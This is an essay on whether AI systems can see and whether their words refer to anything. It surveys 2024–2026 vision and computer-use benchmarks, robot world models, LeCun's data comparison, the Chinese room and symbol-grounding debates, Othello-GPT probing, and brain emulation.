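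There are partial remedies. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) found that prompting some open models to focus on one part of the picture can remove the bias. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36% on the test by Vo and colleagues. But two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, made much the same mistakes as the original five.

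Another test from 2025, *ZeroBench* by Jonathan Roberts and colleagues, became known because all 20 models in its first round scored zero on its 100 difficult questions. The team had used leading models to filter out questions that were too easy, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well models see in general. A test built this way is still useful for measuring later progress.

### Models and children

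BabyVision uses 388 questions like those in picture books and visual development tests for children. They involve spotting small differences, following lines, imagining shapes in three dimensions, and continuing patterns. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

| Skill | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
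|---|---|---|
| Spotting small differences | 92% | 54% |
| Following lines and paths | 95% | 43% |
| Spatial perception | 95% | 46% |
| Continuing patterns | 98% | 54% |

The published table has Gemini's first and third scores the other way round. That looks like a mistake, because a simple average of the individual tasks gives about 53% for small differences and 45% for spatial perception.

Chen and colleagues also gave a shorter test, with only 20 questions, to 80 children from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions, and the age comparisons are rough at best.

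When the models explained their reasoning, they often described shapes in words that left out important details. In one puzzle that involved following tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to bins, Gemini described each route confidently but switched to the wrong line at a crossing. To see whether models would do better by drawing their answers, the researchers tested three image generators on a version of the test made for drawing. The best scored only 18%, and none solved any of the mazes. The need to answer in words therefore probably does not fully explain the failures, although image generators may fail for other reasons.

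### Looking again

People solve many visual problems by moving their eyes, checking a guess, and looking somewhere else. A vision-language model usually encodes a picture once, though it can still give weight to different parts of that encoding as it reasons. Only an experiment can tell us whether this works as well as looking again, so Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, designed a test called ActiveVision.

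Its 17 tasks include tracing a rope through a tangle, counting separate fields in an aerial photograph, and counting patches of cloth that match a template. A program draws random shapes and records the correct answer, then an image generator turns the drawing into something like a photograph. Since the shapes are random and have no names, a short description of the image leaves out the details needed to answer the question.

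In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions, taking about 34 seconds per question. Their success shows that the image generator had not spoiled the answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got three. With only 85 questions, the order of the models is uncertain, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-5.5 got two questions right. It also got two right when they kept the pictures but turned off its reasoning, so the pictures gave it no measurable help without reasoning.

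Some of the errors were systematic. The models missed a larger share of objects when there were more to count. When listing points along a route, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model got a whole route right. When asked which parts of two panels differed, GPT-5.5 at its higher reasoning settings nearly always replied that none did.

The same models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5 rose to 50.6% and GPT-5.5 to 37.6%, though they took 12 to 14 minutes per question. In one maze, Claude's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent drew the resulting route over the picture without detecting that it went through the hedge. Someone who cares only about results could count these programs as part of the system's sight, as we count a microscope as part of a biologist's. The comparison is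 weaker when the system misses its program's errors, because a biologist can usually tell when a microscope is out of focus.

### Whether more computation helps

More computation helps with some of these failures, but not by much. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum increased its ActiveVision score from 2.4% to 10.6%, but made each question almost 100 times as expensive. Claude Fable 5 did no better when its cost per question rose 31-fold. On some of the questions about the altered pictures, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer still.

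Results for larger networks are similar. In one family of open models that Chen and colleagues tested on BabyVision, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 14.6%. The largest had 235 billion, about 59 times as many, and scored 22.2%. In two families that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger models tended to do worse on altered objects than the smaller ones, possibly because they had learned more firmly what the objects normally look like, such as that dogs have four legs.

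These results support the sceptic on one point, that extra computing power has so far done little to improve this kind of sight. They don't rule out that today's training methods could produce it. Gemini 3 Pro scored more than twice as high on BabyVision as the largest of those open models, and nobody outside Google can say how much of the difference came from size and how much from the training data.

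### What has changed since 2024

Researchers keep writing new tests around whatever the latest models can't do. Scores on the best-known tests therefore fell from 78% in 2024 to 10.6% in 2026, though the drop doesn't mean that models see less well.

| Test | Best model and score | People |
|---|---|---|
| BlindTest, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 78% | 100% expected |
| Altered objects, 2025 | o4-mini, 20% | About 45% to 96% |
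| BabyVision, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 50% | 94% |
| ActiveVision, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, 11% | 96% |

Some of the early weaknesses have largely gone. Zhang and colleagues report that leading models score close to the maximum on several tests that exclude questions answerable from text alone, so the models can often read a picture when they have to. Scores on difficult questions about charts are also approaching the maximum. On the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, run by the computer-vision company Roboflow and last updated in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 94.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 93.6%. These scores are too close to rank the two models, and they are hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same questions.

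The failures that persisted into mid-2026 involve following a line through a tangle, counting in a crowded scene, and comparing shapes that have no name. There has been some progress even on these tasks, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 83% on a BabyVision task that involves observing lines, when most other models scored close to zero. The ActiveVision results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the newest models still fail in this way.

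The remaining failures matter in practical work as well as in puzzles. Connectome proofreaders trace thin, tangled neurons through stacks of images, and radiologists search whole images for small abnormalities. A model that describes a photograph well could still be unsuitable for either job.

### Operating a computer

Tests that use fixed pictures leave out a major part of perception, because the model's choices never affect what it sees next. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) makes this point about robots, but it applies equally to a program that operates a computer. The program looks at the screen, clicks or types, and then has to respond to whatever appears.

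OSWorld, the usual test of whether a model can see and act, sets it tasks on a real desktop. In May 2025 the best published score was 38.1%, according to *OSUniverse* (2025). A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, and by September 2026 several companies had reported scores higher than people get, as *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes. Models no longer have serious trouble finding the right button on a screen.

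Most of those tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to claim expenses through an old web portal, find the correct amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

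Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which allow two kinds of score. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them for N tasks, where sᵢ is the fraction of the points earned on task i:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The difference is large. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Its completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the partial score, so the average on the remaining tasks was:

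(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

When it failed to finish a task, it had typically done a little under half of it. An expense claim with the wrong amount may earn most of the points and still be useless. The Chinese company Alibaba reported similar scores for its model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), with 53.3% partial and 21.2% full completion.

OpenAI reports higher scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These probably include credit for partly completed tasks, since a full completion rate of 65.7% would have been three times the best result in June. Comparisons are also inexact because the test has changed. *RSIAgent*, for example, used 82 tasks from an August release. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median time for a person.

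Most of the failures on OSWorld 2.0 had little to do with sight. The models generally saw the screen well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

### Robots and world models

A robot has a harder task than a desktop program, because objects slip, cameras show only one side of things, and mistakes can't simply be undone. One approach is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements instead of words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, succeeded in 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds or surroundings absent from its robot training. Its predecessor, which had learned much less from the web, succeeded in 32%, so knowledge from pictures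 and text did carry over to physical action.

Another approach uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, including after an action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, parts of each video are hidden, and the model predicts their representation (the vectors that an encoder would produce for them) rather than their pixels. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this lets the model learn the parts of the future that are predictable and useful without reconstructing every detail. For example, it can predict the path of a car driving past a tree without predicting how each leaf will flutter.

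V-JEPA 2 correctly classified 77.3% of clips in a standard test of recognising movements. On a test with videos of people cooking, its top five guesses about the next action included the right one only about 40% of the time, though this was the best result so far.

To control a robot, the team trained the model further on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, so that it learned how movements change a scene. The robot then receives a picture of the goal. The model considers many possible sequences of movements, predicts the result of each, and chooses the one that minimises

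distance = | predicted representation − representation of the goal |

The robot makes the first movement, looks again, and repeats the process. Using this method, robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. Meta announced success rates of 65% to 80% for new objects in new places.

This is good for a system that had never been in either room, but not good enough for a household. If a robot had to move five objects and could not retry, it would succeed with all five between 12% and 33% of the time:

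0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12  0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

RT-2's 62% and V-JEPA 2's 65% to 80% can't be ranked because the teams used different robots, objects and tasks. *Active Visual Perception* describes this as a general problem in the field, and adds that it is often hard to tell whether a failure came from the vision model, the choice of where to look, or the control of the arm. Both results also predate the models of 2026, but they fit Moravec's paradox. A toddler can easily pick up a cup, while robots were failing at it about a fifth of the time or more in the same year that language models solved mathematics olympiad problems.

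### LeCun's argument about data

The approach behind V-JEPA 2 comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He thinks language models can't understand the physical world because text carries too little information about it. In a March 2024 post, he compared the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen.

He assumed that the model learns from 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, and has two optic nerves with a million fibres each, carrying about ten bytes per second per fibre:

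text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 5.8 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received about 50 times as much data as the model, even though a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read the text the model was trained on.

The multiplication is correct, but ten bytes per second per fibre looks too high. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second. That is a little over one byte per second per fibre, which cuts the child's total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Training sets have also grown. In later talks, LeCun used one byte per second per fibre for the child and about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each for the model, which makes the two totals roughly equal at 10¹⁴ bytes and removes the factor of 50. The comparison now supports a weaker but still interesting claim, that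 a child gets as much data through the eyes in four years as a model gets from most of the public text on the internet.

Critics also question whether bytes are the right measure. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the data repeats what came before, whereas a page of text can contain conclusions that took people years to reach. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn by prediction only if one part of the data helps to predict another. He has a point, but it means that counting bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn from each source.

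People who are blind from birth are a stronger counterexample, because they develop ordinary common sense about objects and space without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. This suggests that vision is only one way to get the information LeCun thinks language models lack. It isn't evidence that text alone would be enough, because blind people still have touch, hearing and movement.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has been awake to see, yet it does not have a four-year-old's grasp of the physical world. Too little visual data therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gap. Another possible explanation is that a child chooses where to look and sees the results of its own actions, while internet video shows only what someone else chose to film. V-JEPA 2's training data on actions and their results came from 62 hours of robot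 recordings, less than a week of a four-year-old's waking life.

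## Whether a system's words refer to anything

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. Some philosophers would doubt that a robot's word "cup" referred to cups even if the robot always picked up the right cup. Three well-known thought experiments are meant to show that a system could use words flawlessly without referring to anything.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a reader can tell that he didn't, though the story never says so, and Schank's program could answer such questions too.

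Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room, knows no Chinese, and follows English instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A program handles symbols only by their shape.
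2. A person could carry out any program by hand without understanding what its symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Speed plays no part in this. If the argument works, a faster computer is no closer to understanding than a slow one.

One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the instructions and the stores of characters, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

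This assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. Defenders of the systems reply say the memorised program would be a second system in the man's head, separate from his own thoughts. Searle objected that such a system would know only which squiggle follows which, but that is the point in dispute. His better objection was that a stomach also processes information, under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. Defenders therefore have to explain which systems understand and why.

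Critics such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett also distrust the intuition about the man. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A man who did one operation a second without stopping would take about 11,000 years to produce that token. Searle could answer that doing the same steps faster adds nothing, but his second premise still depends on what seems obvious about the man, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a process no one could follow.

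Another reply is that if the program ran a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would have causal connections with the world. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still just matches shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes what the added sense organs supply as "just more Chinese".

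Searle's answer to the robot reply is only as good as his answer to the systems reply, because the man is again one part of a larger system. Searle also pointed out that anyone who thinks the camera matters has given up the claim he was attacking, that a program alone is enough for understanding.

The argument is against functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. It leaves open the possibility of thinking machines. Searle thought that people are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too.

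### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) turned Searle's doubt into a problem that he thought engineers could solve. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines each word only with other words the learner doesn't know.

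His premises are that a symbol's shape is arbitrary and that definitions connect symbols only to other symbols. He concludes that a system with only symbols and definitions can never get from its symbols to the things they stand for. Later work restated this using graph theory. If you draw an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines, the arrows form loops, as when a dictionary defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) concludes that nobody can learn a whole dictionary from its definitions alone, but that a learner who already knows a suitable set of words can learn the rest from definitions. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, estimates that this set contains around 1,000 words.

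For Harnad, someone has grounded the word "apple" directly if they can recognise and handle apples. In 1990 he proposed linking symbols to stored sensory patterns and to the features that distinguish one category from another. He expected neural networks to learn those links, so he was much more hopeful than Searle.

The strongest reply is that a language model learns from trillions of words that people wrote while describing and arguing about the world, which is far more than a dictionary contains. Perhaps only one way of matching words to things would fit all the patterns in that text.

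Emily Bender and Alexander Koller questioned whether a system can learn meaning from text alone in a 2020 thought experiment called the octopus test. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, but never sees what the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They argued that the octopus has only the expressions and cannot work out the intentions from them.

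They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so this prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a harder version in which the islanders never notice the octopus. Without a predicted failure, the argument rests on the intuition that the octopus's replies would still mean nothing.

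The two philosophers answer that the form of language depends partly on the world. People tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and they put words for related things close together. Text therefore contains information about the world its writers lived in. The octopus could learn much of this, but that would not settle whether its signals referred to coconuts.

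### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and argue that only reference reaches the world:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Stored images, sounds and movements | How those images are about dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | Why that network of words fits our world |
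| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" | How the speaker's thoughts are about dogs |
| Epistemic | Facts in a database | How the database is about dogs |
| Referential | Dogs | |

Harnad's sensory patterns belong in the first row. Linking the word "dog" to an image leaves the same problem for the image, because something still has to make it represent a dog.

To explain reference itself, the peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), borrows two conditions from philosophical theories about animals' brains. An internal state refers to something if:

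- it carries information about that thing, because of some chain of causes between them; and
- evolution, learning or training gave it the job of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire but does not refer to it, because nothing selected smoke for carrying that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. If one of them fires when there is no edge, its signal is wrong. The second condition, selection, is needed to explain such errors, since a state that only correlates with its causes can't be wrong.

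Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people can talk about enriched uranium without having been near it, because they learned the word from others.

Predicting the next word looks like a job that concerns only text, so the second condition is harder to meet. The two philosophers appeal to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the chatbot is then trained to give higher-ranked answers. The truth of an answer such as "Paris is the capital of France" depends on the world, so the philosophers argue that if an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, it has acquired the job of tracking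 the world.

A body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to things. In one thought experiment, an implant records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights and movements, but it would only have predicted recordings, much as a language model predicts text. Similarly, if a language model sends commands to a separate robot controller, its words don't come to refer to anything new just because the robot moves.

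Coelho Mollo and Millière treat newer robots differently. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about the published article, they explain that training for vision-language-action models now connects what the system sees with what it does and whether it succeeds. Some internal states then persist because they help produce the right result in the world, which is a more direct route to reference than a human's ranking.

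### Objections to grounding through text

Harnad accepts that many words get their meaning from other words, but he doesn't accept that all of them can. A person who learns about uranium from a book already knows words such as "heavy" and "metal" from handling things. A language model has no words learned this way to start from. He thinks an independent robot that could recognise and handle the things it talked about might mean what it says, but that a program confined to text never could.

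Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that Harnad is asking for sensorimotor grounding, which has the gap shown in their table. He would answer that he means the ability to deal with apples themselves, not a link to stored images of apples. They disagree about reference itself, because Harnad thinks it depends on what a system can do, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think it depends on how the system's internal states came about.

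Fine-tuning also rewards answers that raters think are true. If the raters share a false belief, training strengthens the false answer. So the internal state may have the function of tracking what raters approve of, and facts about France may matter only because the raters know them. Training on problems that a computer can check avoids this difficulty in mathematics and programming, but few statements about cups or dogs can be checked automatically.

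In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the right kind of grounding to ask about but thinks the problem is unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a system's words refer if reference isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that an internal state can refer without the system having a mind or understanding anything. Searle's claim about understanding could therefore still be true even if they are right about reference.

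### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for evidence inside a small language model. They trained it on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", and learned to predict the next one. They did not give it the rules or a description of the board. After training, it predicted an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

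The team then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The best probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. So the activity contained information about the board.

Information can be present without the model using it, so the team also changed the activity. They picked a disc, altered the model's internal state until the probe read the disc as the other colour, and checked which moves the model now predicted. If it was using the board, its predictions should fit the altered position. Across 1,000 cases, half of them with boards that no legal game could produce, the predictions fitted well:

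| Altered board | Average wrong moves after the change | Average wrong moves if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a real game | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Impossible in a real game | 0.06 | 2.59 |

The impossible boards matter most, because the model can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occurred in training.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model uses a simpler code, recording each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Using this code, they could control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven kinds of language model. A method that used no labelled examples matched the models' internal features to the board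 with up to 99% accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the Othello model the best case of text prediction producing reference without fine-tuning, because training preserved the model's internal representation of the board for its usefulness in predicting moves. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a list of moves determines the whole position, whereas ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly.

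In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When they closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell from almost 100% to 67%. Accurate predictions alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has an accurate internal map.

### Colour words and the shape of the world

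Text might preserve the structure of some properties. For example, red is more like orange than like green, and the way people use the words reflects this. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models represent colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

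In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to show. GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colour words, but it may have memorised them, because many web pages list colour names beside their codes. In a similar test with directions such as left and up, GPT-3 coped even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, which is harder to explain by memorisation.

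The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends this idea to everything a model learns. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that large networks are converging on the same representation of reality, whether they learn from text or images, because the same world produced both. To test this, they took 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treats as most similar. They then did the same for its caption with a language model and measured how much the two lists overlapped.

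Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Two random lists of neighbours would score about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023), so the best match was about 16 times better than chance, though more than four-fifths of the neighbours still differed.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can score higher on such measures just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. They concluded that models converge on local relationships, which is a weaker claim than convergence on a shared picture of reality.

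A perfect match would not establish reference either. Turning a colour wheel by a third while leaving the colour names in place puts "red" on green and "green" on blue. The similarities between neighbours stay the same, but every name is now wrong. Real colour space is less symmetrical than a wheel, which might rule out this swap, but the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that structure alone does very little to determine which things a description is about. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) criticises Anders Søgaard's proposal to ground words by matching a language model's vectors to a vision model's. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think matching structure is insufficient, so they add causes and selection.

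### What blind people know about colour

People born blind have learned about colour without seeing it, so they can help show how much people can learn from what others tell them. In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults knew about colour. The blind adults were less likely to say that a banana is yellow or that a stop sign is red. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects.

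So people can understand how colour works without having seen any. The results also show that reciting colour facts is a poor measure of that understanding. A language model will almost always call bananas yellow, so it would match sighted people's answers to that question better than some blind people do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium argument fits this evidence well, since when blind people say "red", the word refers to red through what others have told them. Harnad answers that blind people ground what they hear in their own experience of touch, sound and movement. The study doesn't show which view is right for a system with no senses. No human could provide that comparison, because a child without any senses could not receive language.

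Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people and models more broadly in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They asked language models to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience that meaning through a sense such as sight or smell, or through moving a part of the body.

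The models agreed best with people on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory ratings, and worst on movement ratings. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings, which suggests that the images supplied something the text had not. The comparison is imperfect because those models may have differed from the text-only ones in other ways.

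This is good evidence that text omits part of how people think about physical things, but weaker evidence about whether a system's words refer to anything. People born blind might also differ from sighted raters when rating how strongly they experience a rainbow through sight, but they still refer to rainbows when they use the word.

### Brooks and the soda cans

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so engineers should connect it to sensors and motors from the start. Like Moravec, he pointed to how long evolution took to produce perception and movement. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal has both, and he thought AI research had been wrong to start with reasoning.

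Brooks also thought a robot often needs no internal model of its surroundings, because it can look again. He wrote that the world is its own best model. His group at MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviours that each connected sensing with action. One robot, Herbert, wandered round offices collecting empty soda cans. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when they stopped turning.

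The robot Herbert could do useful work without any symbols for cans or offices, but nobody has extended this hand-built approach to anything like human intelligence. Language models gained much of their skill in mathematics and conversation before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. This counts against Brooks's view that reasoning must grow out of physical skill, though his claim that physical skill is the harder part has held up much better.

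Herbert's electronics linked finding a can to reaching for it by monitoring the wheels, so even a perfect emulation of the electronics would never reach for anything without wheels to monitor. A human brain also gets much of its information from the effects of its own movements.

### Senses for an emulated brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation includes sensory input, because a brain's next state depends on its inputs as well as its present state. Copying the rules and the starting state is therefore not enough to reproduce what the original would have done. Without the inputs, the emulated brain's states would differ from the original's from the start. It might dream or remember, as a sleeping person does, but it couldn't see anything around it.

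Zanichelli and colleagues describe embodiment as two-way translation, in which a program has to turn light and sound into activity in the right sensory neurons and turn the brain's output into speech or movement. The program also has to supply chemical signals from the body, such as hormones. The body can be a robot or a simulation, and its surroundings can also be simulated. Embodied models of young zebrafish already reproduce the way the fish swim along with a moving background, but connecting a brain model to a body is not yet standard practice.

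The eyes send the brain little data, about 10 million bits per second each, or roughly 2.5 megabytes a second together. The event-driven model of a whole brain has to move about 0.7 petabytes a second internally, nearly 300 million times as much. The difficulty is sending the right spikes along the right fibres at the right time.

An emulation may tolerate some inaccuracy in its input if it can learn. A cochlear implant replaces the normal input to some 30,000 fibres of the auditory nerve with signals from about 20 electrodes. Many deaf people learn to understand speech with one, but this takes time and depends on changes in their synapses. An emulation whose synapses never changed could not adjust and would need much more accurate input.

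An emulation that runs far slower than a brain could not keep up with live video, but it could keep up with a simulated world slowed down to match.

With suitable inputs, a faithful emulation would perceive as the original person does, at least as far as an experimenter can measure. Its visual cortex would receive the same signals and respond by the same rules, so the emulated person would recognise the same faces, fall for the same illusions, and reach for a cup in the same way. This follows from the meaning of "faithful" and requires no separate theory of vision, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build one.

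An emulation would also inherit the person's limits. In a 2011 study, Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery gave them sight for the first time. They could match one seen object with another 92% of the time, but matched an object they had felt with one they saw only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gaining sight had not immediately enabled them to connect what they saw with what they had felt. An emulation of someone who had never seen would presumably have the same trouble with a camera, while an emulation of a sighted adult would already have the connections formed by years of seeing.

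Even if no computer can emulate a brain today, that is therefore not evidence that computers must be blind. A faithful emulation with senses would be a counterexample to the blindness proposition, at least as a claim about what computers can do.

### Whether the emulation would understand

Reference is less of a problem for an emulated adult than for a language model. The emulation's internal states would come from a person who had held cups and learned the word for them. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, the emulation could inherit that history, because its builders would have copied those states for the role they played in the person's brain. CerebroSim's random synapses have no such history, so nothing in that network refers to cups, even though it has as many neurons as a person.

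Searle would still deny that the emulation understood anything. He imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, carried out by a man turning valves on water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes give the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. He argued that such a program copies only the pattern of firing and leaves out the brain's power to produce understanding.

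David Chalmers offered the best-known reply in 1995. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If conscious experience disappeared along the way, it would either vanish with the replacement of a single neuron or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both very implausible, and concluded that experience depends on how the parts are organised, not on what they are made of. One could make the same argument about understanding. Searle was willing to accept that a person's inner life could fade while the behaviour continued, so the argument would not have persuaded him.

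Much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing understanding is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares simulating a mind with simulating the weather, which makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator really does add. If understanding is like rain, an emulation could see a cup, name it and pick it up without understanding anything, whereas if it is like addition, a faithful copy of the process is enough. Measuring the emulation's behaviour could not settle the question, since both sides expect it to behave exactly like the person.
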